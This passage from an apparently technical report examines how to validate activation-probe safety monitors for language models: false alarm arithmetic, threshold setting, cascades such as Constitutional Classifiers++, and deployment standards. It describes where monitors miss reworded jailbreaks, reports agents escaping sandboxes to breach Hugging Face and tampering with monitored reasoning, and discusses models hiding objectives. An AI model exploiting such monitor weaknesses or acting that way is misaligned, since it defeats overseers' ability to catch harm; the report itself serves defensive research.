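- The share of all rewordings that the monitor doesn't flag is 450/1,000, or 45%, which exaggerates its failures.
- The share of harmful replies that it misses is 120/400, or 30%. This is its false negative rate under attack.
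- The share of all attempts that end in an unflagged harmful reply is 120/1,000, or 12%. This measures the model and monitor together, and it could be low just because the model refuses well.

The report should give the last two figures and the false positive rate at the same threshold. That rate should cover harmless inputs that resemble the attacks in form. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, the Llama probe also caught 100% of another group of attacks, but it flagged 100% of the harmless prompts in the same test.

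The team can use the same attacks on a monitor built on a circuit to test whether hiding the signal removes the behaviour. For every attempt, it should record the circuit's activity and have someone judge the reply. If the argument is right, replies should become harmless as the signal falls to its normal level for harmless prompts. One verified harmful reply at that level shows that the circuit provides no guarantee. If many attempts produce none, the argument has passed a serious test, but only for attackers with the knowledge and number of attempts the team allowed.

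## Setting the threshold and handling false alarms

The seventh premise is that the monitor's errors are tolerable at the real base rate of harmful behaviour. Such behaviour is usually rare, so even a very low false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct ones.

### Equal AUROC, different detection

Suppose two monitors both have an AUROC of 0.98. Monitor A scores 96% of real cases above every harmless conversation, but scores the other 4% no differently from harmless ones. Monitor B scores every real case above 98% of harmless conversations and below the remaining 2%, which are perhaps questions about pasted documents. At a threshold with a 0.01% false positive rate, A catches 96% of real cases and B catches none, because B would have to flag 2% of harmless conversations before it caught any.

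Real detectors differ in this way too. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that read a model's internals on twelve families of jailbreak. On Llama-3-8B, a detector called MTK had an average AUROC of 0.96, and a linear probe had 0.94. With thresholds meant to flag 1% of harmless prompts, MTK caught 17% of attacks and the probe caught 42%, so the probe was much more useful despite its lower AUROC. None of the four did better than 42%.

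A small change in the threshold can also greatly change how many attacks a monitor catches. On Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.94 for one family of attacks that add a suffix to the request. It caught 11% of these attacks at a false positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%, because most of the attacks' scores were just below the stricter threshold.

A probe with an AUROC of 0.84, like some of Pandey's, would catch only about 1% of real cases at a false positive rate of 0.01%, if its scores for real cases and for negatives are normally distributed with equal spread.

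### The share of alarms that are real

Let π be the base rate, T the share of real cases that the monitor catches, and F its false positive rate. By Bayes' rule,

share of alarms that are real = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations, of which 100 are real cases, so π is 0.00001. The table shows the results for three monitoring systems. The last one sends every alarm to a second check, which keeps 95% of the real alarms and 2% of the false ones.

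| System | Real cases caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 90%, F = 1% | 90 | about 100,000 | 0.09% |
| T = 90%, F = 0.01% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| T = 90%, F = 0.01%, plus the second check | about 86 | about 20 | 81% |

Moving from the first row to the second requires a better monitor, because raising the threshold lowers T as well as F. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, a monitor that catches 90% of real cases at F = 1% catches only about 46% at F = 0.01%.

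Researchers often treat 1% as a strict false positive rate. Tehabsim and colleagues call it the stricter, deployment-oriented setting, and *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) measures how many real cases a probe finds at that rate. In this example, a monitor with that rate would still raise 100,000 false alarms alongside 90 real cases.

Test sets can hide the false-alarm problem because they contain so many real cases. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors that look for compromised or malfunctioning agents. In the test sets that included both normal and abnormal samples, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples. Abbasi and colleagues then trained their own detector on records of agents' tool calls. It had an AUROC of 0.88,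 but at an attack rate of 2% it would raise about 12 false alarms for every correct one.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on the kind of harmless traffic. It ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% when only the proportion of hard negatives changed. The 2% base rate is also generous, at 2,000 times the one in the example above.

The same arithmetic applies outside AI. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) gives the example of a tool for predicting violence with an AUROC of about 0.70. If half the people assessed become violent, about 70% of its high-risk flags are correct. If 3% do, only about 10% of the flags are correct, although the AUROC is unchanged.

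According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months, over tens of millions of trajectories. People can review that many alerts, which amount to at most about one per 10,000 trajectories. Many came from deliberate tests by staff. OpenAI also says that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many cases went unnoticed by both the employees and the monitor.

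### When a second check helps less

Checks are simpler to combine using the odds form of Bayes' rule, in which the odds that an alarm is real equal the odds before the check multiplied by T/F. In the example, the initial odds are about 1 to 100,000. The first monitor multiplies them by 0.9/0.0001 = 9,000, and the second check by 0.95/0.02 = 47.5. The final odds are about 4.3 to 1, a probability of 81%.

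If the second check's error rates were measured on all traffic, this multiplication assumes that the two checks' errors are independent among real cases and among harmless ones. That assumption is often wrong. Both checks may flag a conversation about defending against a cyberattack for the same reason, and they may have learned the same mistakes from the same labels. Suppose the second check flags 2% of all harmless conversations but 30% of those that the first monitor has already flagged. About 300 false alarms then remain instead of 20, and only 22% of the remaining alarms are real.

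Harmless questions about documents would probably trigger many false alarms in a monitor built on the ten heads that seemed to produce agreement with false claims. A second probe on the same heads would raise many of the same false alarms. A language model that reads the text might detect that the user never made a false claim.

Some evidence suggests that probes and text classifiers make different mistakes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that the scores of a probe and a text classifier were less correlated than the scores of two text classifiers. Averaging the probe's score with the classifier's also stopped more attacks than using either alone. However, they measured the correlation on jailbreak attempts, so it is better evidence about misses than about false alarms. A team should measure the second check's error rates on cases that the first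 monitor has flagged, since those are the cases it will receive.

### How many harmless cases a test needs

If a monitor's false positive rate is p, the chance that it raises no false alarms on n independent harmless cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is approximately

p = 3/n

Showing that the false-alarm rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 harmless cases if none of them triggers a false alarm, and about 47,000 if one does.

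In the Gemini study, the plain attention probe flagged none of 812 harmless long prompts, which puts an upper bound of 0.37% on its false alarm rate for such prompts. At that rate, 10 million of them would produce 37,000 false alarms. The test set also had 33,132 ordinary short prompts, enough to show a rate below 0.01% if none had been flagged, but the selected probe flagged about 0.7% of them.

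To estimate the false alarm rate, the team can run the monitor on a random sample of 30,000 conversations and have people read only those it flags. If real cases are as rare as one in 100,000, a sample of that size will usually contain none. Measuring the detection rate takes fewer conversations, but they must be real cases, which are harder to find. If the monitor catches 90 of 100 independent real cases, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is about 82% to 95%.

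The sample has to consist of independent cases. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested probes on an agent that operates business software through a browser. The test produced 2,237 scored actions, but the data for setting the threshold contained only 23 independent harmless task templates. Gao gives the exact minimum for setting a threshold with 95% confidence:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

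The minimum is 59 harmless cases for a false positive rate of 5% and 29 for 10%. With only the minimum, the threshold has to be the highest score among those cases. Gao had 23, too few for either rate, and so set no threshold, even though the probe had an AUROC of 0.87.

A monitor may check an agent before every action, and a single false alarm can interrupt the whole task. The chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of checks. With 100 independent checks, a false alarm rate of 0.01% per check becomes about 1% per task. If false alarms tend to occur together, the rate per task is lower, so a team should measure it on complete tasks instead of calculating it from the rate per check.

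In another of Gao's experiments, an agent read tool results that contained planted instructions, and a probe predicted whether the agent would carry them out. The agent attempted each task ten times. On individual attempts, the probe had an AUROC of 0.92. Gao then set a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of tasks, counting a task if the probe flagged any of its safe attempts. At that threshold, the probe caught none of the 38 tasks in which at least one attack succeeded.

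### Setting the threshold on realistic traffic

A simple way to set a threshold is to choose a target false positive rate, score a sample of harmless conversations, and pick the value that this share of the scores exceeds. The false positive rate will then be close to the target on similar traffic.

Tehabsim and colleagues tested detectors on traffic that differed from the data used to set their thresholds. They set thresholds to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and applied them to ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users. MTK flagged 12% to 27% of the harmless ToxicChat prompts, depending on the model. On another set of real conversations, the false positive rate exceeded 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. One of those detectors reads only text. The Dolly sample had just 200 prompts, but setting MTK's threshold on a ToxicChat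 sample of the same size gave a lower false positive rate, so the small sample doesn't explain the gap.

Resetting the thresholds on real users' prompts brought the false positive rates close to 5%, but detection fell. The share of attacks that the linear probe caught dropped from 95% to 71% on Llama-2 and from 77% to 40% on Vicuna, another open model. Much of the original detection rate had come from a threshold that was too low for real traffic.

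Gao had a similar problem even though the tasks used to set the threshold and the tasks used to test it came from the same benchmark. A threshold meant to limit false alarms to 10% of tasks produced them in 14 of 75, or 19%. If both sets of tasks had come from the same distribution, the chance of at least 14 false alarms would have been about 0.2%.

The best sample is therefore recent traffic from the product the monitor will protect, including its unusual formats and languages. Once the monitor is running, the share of all traffic it flags provides a check on the false positive rate, which can't be noticeably higher than that share when real cases are rare.

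### What each kind of error costs

Someone still has to decide how many false alarms are worth one additional real case. Kramár and colleagues made this choice explicit for Gemini by choosing the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates on the validation data:

weighted error = Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here eᵢ is the error rate on one dataset and wᵢ is its weight. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives, so one percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic counted as much as 10 points of missed attacks. The validation data contained no hard negatives, so their weight affected only the final test score.

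These weights apply to rates, so what they imply about individual cases depends on the base rate. The expected cost per conversation is

(1 − π) × F × cost of a false alarm + π × M × cost of a miss

where M is the false negative rate. If one conversation in 100,000 is an attack, weights of 50 and 5 amount to treating a missed attack as about 10,000 times as costly as a false alarm. If one in 1,000 is an attack, the same weights imply a ratio of only about 100. A team should first estimate the costs of individual errors and the base rate, then derive the weights.

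Kramár and colleagues initially gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 after finding that the detectors missed too many. The table shows the selected design's error rates, in percent, under each weight. The new weight could also have changed which of the 100 training runs they selected, so the change in threshold may not account for the whole difference.

| Error | Weight of 1 for misses | Weight of 5 for misses |
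|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Short hard negatives flagged | 2.0 | 6.7 |
| Short attacks missed | 16.7 | 8.6 |
| Long attacks missed | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| Reworded attacks missed | 69.6 | 42.5 |

Neither version could send its alarms straight to human reviewers on a large service, because even 0.2% of 10 million prompts is 20,000. But either could select prompts for a more resource-intensive check.

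### Cascades with two thresholds

A cascade can use two thresholds to divide the probe's scores into three ranges. If s is the probe's score and τ₁ is lower than τ₂, the decision is

- harmless if s ≤ τ₁
- the second monitor's decision if τ₁ < s < τ₂
- harmful if s ≥ τ₂

Its error rates are

false positive rate = P(s ≥ τ₂ | harmless) + P(τ₁ < s < τ₂ | harmless) × f

false negative rate = P(s ≤ τ₁ | real) + P(τ₁ < s < τ₂ | real) × m

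where f and m are the second monitor's false positive and false negative rates on the cases it receives. Suppose 0.005% of harmless conversations score above τ₂ and 5% fall between the thresholds, where the second monitor flags 0.1% of them. The cascade's false positive rate is 0.005% + 0.005% = 0.01%. If 10% of real cases score below τ₁ and 60% fall in the middle, where the second monitor misses a tenth, the cascade misses 10% + 6% = 16%.

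Conversations that score above τ₂ bypass the second monitor, so τ₂ has to be high enough to keep false alarms rare without it. If a team can't show that it is, the team can drop τ₂ and send every conversation above τ₁ to the second monitor. τ₁ controls most of the running cost, because it determines how much harmless traffic the second monitor has to process.

To choose the two thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start by sending every prompt to the language model. They then gradually let the probe handle the prompts it scores lowest and highest. At each step, they move whichever threshold adds less error per language-model call avoided.

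The selected probe had a weighted test error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash when it read every prompt. A cascade of the two had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The cascade's error was lowest when it sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, and rose when it sent more. Flash was a better second monitor than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of cost.

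These comparisons are uncertain because most of the cascades' 95% confidence intervals overlap. Much of the uncertainty comes from the probe, whose performance varies with its random starting point. Kramár and colleagues also plotted the cascades by trying different thresholds on the test data, so the best ones probably look slightly better than they would on new data. The evidence for the large saving in computation is much stronger than the evidence for the small improvement in accuracy.

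### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ is a cascade designed for Claude's real traffic. It looks for jailbreaks that extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the model's activations throughout the conversation, including while the model writes its reply. It doesn't rely on a circuit. If its score passes a threshold, the system calls a text classifier that Cunningham and colleagues trained from Claude Haiku 4.5. This classifier reads the reply together with the user's request, because a reply about "food flavourings" can look innocent until the request reveals that the phrase stands for dangerous chemicals. The final score combines both:

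final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe cannot block a reply by itself, however high its score, so many more false alarms are acceptable. A month-long trial scored Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic from December 2025 without acting on it, which is called a shadow deployment. The probe forwarded about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

The table compares this system with three earlier ones. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

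| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate classifiers for requests and replies | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both together | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in a cascade | 28 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

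Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the probe-based system adds only about 1% to the protected model's computation. The system refused slightly more traffic than the two before it, although the three protected different models at different times. Anthropic also reports an 87% reduction in refusals from the original system's rate of 0.38%, but the reduction is about a third compared with the last-generation system in the table.

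A flag rate of 0.05% means 5,000 flags in 10 million conversations. If only 100 of the 10 million were real cases, at most 2% of the flags could be correct. That may be acceptable when a harmless user loses one reply to a flag, but it would be a poor basis for closing accounts without another check. The flag rate is also an average over all traffic. When Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe by itself, it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, so scientists may get a disproportionate share of the false alarms.

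Outside testers, competing for rewards of up to $35,000, spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts trying to break the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that gets sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. This is a much more demanding test than a fixed set of known attacks, but one success is too few to rank the systems with confidence. At the previous generation's rate, testers would find an average of about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and would still have about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Bounty participants also found no universal jailbreak for the cascade of two text classifiers, but experts outside the bounty programme later found one, with considerable effort and automated tools.

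## Judging whether the evidence is enough to deploy

It is acceptable for Anthropic's probe to flag 5.5% of traffic because each alarm only triggers a second check. A score that is good enough for one action can be much too poor for another, so a team has to decide what an alarm will trigger before it can judge the evidence.

### Four uses and what an error costs

- As a research tool, the score suggests what to examine next. A researcher who follows a bad lead loses some time, and further experiments should expose the mistake.
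- In logging, the monitor records alarms and people read some of them later. A false alarm wastes a few minutes. A miss leaves the company no worse off than before, unless it takes a quiet log as proof that nothing happened.
- As the first stage of a cascade, the monitor chooses which cases get a second check. False alarms cost computation, but the second check never gets a chance to correct a miss.
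- A monitor that blocks on its own makes the final decision. A false alarm costs a harmless user a reply or ruins an agent's task, and a miss lets the harm through.

The evidence should get stronger in that order, because each use leaves fewer chances to correct a mistake. As an example of the first use, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the tool that translates activations into text to find possible problems during the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, then checked them with independent methods. The tool's training rewards a description if a second network can reconstruct the activation from it, whether or not the description is true. Such descriptions are acceptable as leads, but blocking a reply because of one would be reckless.

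Whether to act on an alarm also depends on how drastic the action is. Let p be the share of alarms that are real, B the benefit of acting on a real one, and C the cost of acting on a false one. Acting is worthwhile on average if pB > (1 − p)C, which means

p > C / (B + C)

If stopping a harmful reply does 1,000 times as much good as wrongly blocking a harmless one does harm, blocking is justified once about one alarm in 1,000 is real. If the monitor's alarms are used to close accounts instead, and closing a guilty user's account does only twice as much good as closing an innocent user's does harm, at least a third of the alarms have to be real.

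This formula can make logging look more demanding than blocking, since ten minutes of an expert's time may be worth more than one lost reply. But reviewers can start with the highest scores and stop when they run out of time, whereas a blocking monitor has to decide every case.

### Standards that researchers have proposed

One proposal, taken from older safety engineering, is to write a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It breaks the main claim into smaller ones and links each to evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides templates for AI that cover seven families of evidence: empirical, mechanistic, comparative, expert-driven, operational, model-based and formal. For a monitor on the ten heads that seemed to produce agreement with false claims, patching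 results would be mechanistic evidence, held-out tests would be empirical, and a month of logs would be operational.

This format makes gaps easier to find, because someone has to write down which evidence supports which claim. But sorting evidence into families doesn't determine how much is enough. Twenty successful patching experiments would fill the mechanistic part of a safety case without measuring the monitor's false positive rate.

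Other proposals would improve the mechanistic evidence itself. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They find that many current claims fall short because interventions affect several behaviours at once, work on some inputs but not on similar ones, or produce results that fit several explanations equally well.

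They illustrate the last problem with a translation model trained on data in which every doctor is male. A neuron that makes the model choose masculine words might respond to doctors or to men. Examples from that data can't show which, but a sentence about a female doctor could. The ten heads pose the same problem until someone tests whether they respond to agreement or just to the content of the user's message.

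These requirements are sensible for a scientific claim, but a claim about what causes a behaviour can meet them all and still be useless for building a monitor. A monitor needs a component that signals the behaviour.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes a case where peer review wasn't enough. Two reviewed papers gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour, and a third found that both were partly right but not comparable because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers keep adding replications, failed replications and criticism to published work. Good practice could then develop into guidelines, such as testing on counterfactual inputs, reporting unfavourable cases and running the method on a scrambled model to check that it finds nothing.

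They warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and that people shouldn't trust an audit system until it has been shown to work in practice. Their guidelines are also meant for research claims, and some would be wrong as conditions for deployment. For example, they recommend following up a probe with causal interventions. That is right for someone claiming that the model uses the information, but a monitor only has to detect the behaviour.

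### Whether behavioural tests can be enough

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that some safety claims need evidence from inside the model. Its main example is the claim that a model has no hidden objective. A model that hides an objective throughout testing produces the same record as one that never had it, so no amount of output testing can distinguish them. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for more limited claims, such as bounds on bias or robustness, and that interpretability isn't yet mature enough to supply the missing evidence by itself.

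They propose a trial in which a developer states a specific claim, for example that the model reliably refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons. The developer supports it with a probe, a patching result and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent verifier repeats all three in a secure computing environment and publishes the outcome even if the replication fails. The verifier or another independent body sets minimum results in advance:

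- an AUROC of at least 0.95 for the probe on held-out cases of concealment
- an ablation effect of at least 1.5 standard deviations of the refusal rate
- some positive difference between the model before and after training.

Few other proposals are this concrete, but monitors too weak to deploy could meet the first minimum, an AUROC of 0.95. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a probe with that AUROC detects 50% of cases at a false positive rate of 1%, and about 8% at 0.01%. Seth and Sankarapu chose 0.95 with reference to a deception probe that reportedly scored 0.96 to 0.999 and caught at least 95% of deceptive replies at a 1% false positive rate. Those figures match the results of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, but their probe's detection rate fell to 73.2% when Cooney and colleagues corrected the threshold. An error like that can leave AUROC unchanged, so a standard based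 on AUROC would not have detected it.

The second minimum could reject a monitor that works, because redundancy can make a component that signals the behaviour look unimportant in an ablation test.

Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection is that a probe result can be reproducible, and an ablation predictable, without either having much to do with safety. Unreliable mechanistic evidence would then replace unreliable behavioural evidence. They reply that agreement between three kinds of evidence is more convincing than any one kind alone, and that governments should ask developers for narrower claims if the trial fails. That is reasonable, but all three kinds can rely on the same unrepresentative prompts, in which case they will agree for the wrong reason.

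Probes have the original problem too, because someone has to know how often a probe would detect a hidden objective. Suppose a team thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has one, and a probe that almost never raises a false alarm doesn't flag the model. The chance falls to about 1% if the probe would detect 90% of models with hidden objectives, but only to about 7% if it would detect 30% of them.

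To estimate that detection rate, researchers need models known to hide something, and they usually have to build these themselves. The probes that Cooney and colleagues tested did much worse on models trained to lie than on models told to lie, so results on artificial cases may not carry over to natural ones. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, which covers the work of Google DeepMind's safety team, Shah and Farquhar (2026) also say that evaluations robust to a deceptive model would be hugely important but seem very intractable.

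### What official bodies require

No official body appears to have set a validation standard for monitors that read activations. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for safety measures that withstand adversarial pressure, but it doesn't specify a detection rate, false positive rate or test procedure for such monitors.

The EU's AI Act is no more precise. Seth and Sankarapu point out that its article on human oversight requires overseers to interpret a system's output correctly, but doesn't specify how faithful an interpretation has to be or how to verify it. They examined seven laws and policies in detail, including California's SB 53 and South Korea's AI Basic Act. None of the seven gave independent verifiers enough access to check every kind of claim. They compared only four of the 21 entries in their wider inventory with the legal text.

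The British AI Security Institute has published assessments rather than requirements. For *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), the institute's researchers interviewed 25 experts and concluded that simple methods such as linear probes are starting to enter production, but that more advanced ways of examining a model's internals aren't mature enough for broad safety-critical use. The institute wrote in December 2026 that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

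Industry hasn't filled the gap. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends developing standards for monitoring a model's chain of thought (its written reasoning). Such standards wouldn't apply to a monitor that reads attention heads.

### What the developers do

According to Lindsey, Anthropic runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That supports using them for logging or as a second check, but not for blocking on their own. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly describes monitoring after the fact separately from measures that block an action, in its appendix on internal use.

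Lindsey also explains why Anthropic isn't waiting for better tools. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This is a good reason to add activation monitors to existing defences early, but not to let them block replies on weaker evidence, because their false alarms would be just as harmful.

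Shah and Farquhar report that Google DeepMind's interpretability team helped put probes into production to counter misuse. Adding the probes was complex because they affect many parts of the system that serves the model. For misaligned behaviour by the model itself, the company relies heavily on monitoring the chain of thought.

OpenAI also puts more weight on text, although it uses activation probes as a first layer. Its paper *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a weaker model monitors a stronger agent better when it can read the agent's chain of thought, and that giving the monitor more compute helps more when it has this access.

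In July 2026, agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's claim that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running.

The claim may well be right, but it was made in hindsight about one known incident, with no false positive rate. Henry also reports that outside investigators found successful tampering in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. All of it was small in scale, but it shows that agents may interfere with the text a monitor reads.

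The incident also shows that the monitor has to be switched on wherever the risk exists, a condition the seven premises leave out. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) lists this first among six claims that independent evaluators working inside a company should test. Two of the others are that the monitors would detect an agent running outside the company's control and that the monitors are trustworthy. Trustworthiness matters because developers often build monitors from their own models.

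### Minimum results for each use

The table is our own synthesis, not a published standard. Its numbers are judgements for a service where a user loses one reply when the monitor blocks it wrongly. The 0.05% limit in the last row is based on the share of real traffic that Anthropic's full cascade flagged. A team that wants to close accounts would need a stricter limit.

| Premise | Test | Research tool | Logging | Second check | Blocking alone |
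|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The circuit is real | Ablation and patching, with random sets of the same size as controls | Clearly larger effect than random sets | Needed only if the team cites the circuit as evidence | As for logging | As for logging |
| 2. It is specific | Ablation during unrelated tasks | Report the damage to other tasks | Include harmless cases from every damaged task in later tests | As for logging | As for logging, with a separate false positive rate for each task |
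| 3. Its activity signals the behaviour | Held-out cases, shuffled labels, simple baselines | Better than shuffled labels | Finds cases that existing monitors miss, or finds them at lower cost | Catches 90% of real cases while forwarding at most 10% of traffic | Matches the best simple alternative at the same false positive rate |
| 4. It holds in the deployed checkpoint | Repeat the detection test there | Name the checkpoint | Better than chance there | Meets row 3 there | Meets row 3 there, with people judging a sample of replies |
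| 5. It holds on real traffic | Held-out sources, and a trial run that takes no action | None | A trial run | Catches 80% of every major kind of real case | Catches 90% of every major kind |
| 6. It holds under attack | Attackers who know about the monitor | None | Report results on public attacks | Test attacks on the whole cascade, and send some low-scoring cases to the second check | Misses at most 10% of harmful replies from attackers with realistic knowledge and numbers of attempts |
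| 7. The errors are tolerable | Count alarms at the real base rate | None | At least 1% of the alarms people read are real | The whole cascade meets the limit for its final action | False positive rate below 0.05% with 95% confidence |

Meeting the last limit takes about 6,000 independent harmless cases without a false alarm. The minimum detection rates apply when the company relies on the monitor to control a risk. If the monitor only adds to defences that are already adequate, a lower detection rate is acceptable, but the limits on false alarms stay the same.

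The first two rows don't become stricter from left to right. A researcher who publishes a claim about a circuit needs the causal tests, but a whole-layer probe can meet the requirements for blocking even if no one has found a circuit.

### A strong mechanism with a weak detector

The heads that Pandey found for sycophancy and lying do well in the research column because they clearly beat random heads in the patching tests. Ablating them had opposite effects in different models, so a researcher has to name the checkpoint each result comes from.

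It is harder to judge whether the evidence is enough for logging. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations, users make a false claim in 1% of them, and the model agrees with 3.5% of those claims, the rate for Llama-3.3-70B. The model would then agree with 3,500 false claims. Suppose also that the probe separates false claims from everything else with an AUROC of 0.84, that its scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, and that they don't depend on whether the model agrees.

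If reviewers read the 1,000 highest-scoring conversations, about 580 will contain a false claim, and the model will have agreed with it in about 20 of those. A random sample of 1,000 would contain fewer than one real case on average. So even this weak detector could help someone collect examples, and its 2% rate of real alarms is above the minimum in the table. But the estimate assumes that the probe works as well on real traffic as on trivia questions, which Pandey didn't test. It also depends on the very highest scores, where the assumption of a normal distribution is least reliable.

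The probe is inadequate as the first stage of a cascade. To catch 90% of false claims, it would also have to forward about 45% of the other conversations, so the second monitor would process nearly half of all traffic. The probe is also unsuitable for blocking, because most alarms would come from conversations in which the model had corrected the user.

The evidence supports using the circuit for research and perhaps for a logging trial. Before any trial, the team should retrain the probe on examples labelled by what the model did.

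### A well-tested probe without a circuit

Kramár and colleagues reported no circuit for their Gemini probe, so the first two rows of the table don't apply. The fourth row is less of a concern than usual because they trained and tested the probe on Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, not on a smaller stand-in.

The probe easily meets the minimums for detection in research and logging. Using it to select prompts for a second check is also reasonable, with reservations. The selected probe meets the table's minimums on short and long attacks, but it caught only 74% of multi-turn attacks, below the required 80%. A cascade can forward more traffic than a single threshold would flag, so the team could lower the threshold. That should catch more multi-turn attacks, but the team would have to measure how many. The team would also have to send a random sample of low-scoring prompts to the second monitor, because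 the probe missed 42.5% of the reworded attacks.

That miss rate also rules out blocking alone, as does the number of false alarms. At a false positive rate of 0.7% and a base rate of one attack in 100,000, the probe would stop about 90 attacks in 10 million conversations but wrongly block about 70,000 conversations, or nearly 800 for each attack stopped. That might be acceptable for some kinds of attack, but the service would still have no defense against users who reword their requests. These are the published error rates for one version of the probe, and production probes may have different ones.

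So the monitor with no known mechanism qualifies for a more demanding use than the one whose mechanism Pandey studied in twelve models.

### What a circuit adds when a monitor has been tested

A circuit can raise a team's confidence that a monitor will generalise, but it adds much less once the monitor has good test results. Suppose that, before testing, a team gives its monitor a 50% chance of catching at least 80% of real cases on unfamiliar traffic, and that a well-supported circuit would raise this to 70%. The team then runs a test that a monitor meeting this standard is 20 times as likely to pass as one that falls short. If the monitor passes, the team should be about 95% confident without the circuit and 98% confident with it, so the circuit adds fewer than three percentage points, compared with 20 before the test.

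Knowing the mechanism is more useful where testing is difficult. If there are only a handful of real cases, as with hidden objectives, no one can measure the detection rate precisely, and knowledge of the mechanism may be the best available guide to which examples are realistic. There may also be no labels at all. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons in open-weight models by examining what activates them and what they contribute to the output. Without any labelled training data, these neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches. They usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so a team that has labels should normally use them.

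A circuit can also improve the tests by showing which harmless conversations to collect. For the ten heads, these include questions about documents. The measured false positive rate then reflects the better tests, so the team doesn't need to count the circuit as separate evidence.

A circuit might also protect against untried attacks if the model can't produce the behaviour without that circuit. Shah and Farquhar of Google DeepMind make a comparable argument for monitoring the chain of thought. They argue that a model can't complete a sufficiently difficult task without writing out its reasoning, so the text has to contain the relevant information, though this doesn't guarantee that anyone can understand it. Their team tested the argument on tasks that required written reasoning and found that models struggled to evade monitors.

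A team that wants a circuit to count in the sixth row of the table should have attackers try to evade both a monitor that reads the circuit and a whole-layer probe. If the attackers evade both equally often, the circuit shouldn't count as evidence of robustness.

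## Keeping the monitor valid after deployment

A monitor's test results apply to the weights, prompt format, serving system and mix of traffic used in the test, all of which can change after deployment. Developers fine-tune models, release new checkpoints, rewrite system prompts and quantize weights (store them in fewer bits) to save money. A new tokenizer splits text differently, so a probe that reads a message's last token may read a different piece of a word. A software upgrade can also send the probe the wrong activations without an error message.

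### Old probes on updated models

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then ran the same probes after changing the models in up to twelve ways. The probes detected harmful prompts, high-stakes situations, personal information, and unsafe requests among similar-sounding safe ones. Using six layers and five training samples for each probe, Duan made 2,520 comparisons.

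| Change to the model | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (three kinds) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 2% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| Fine-tuning a quantized model (QLoRA) | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

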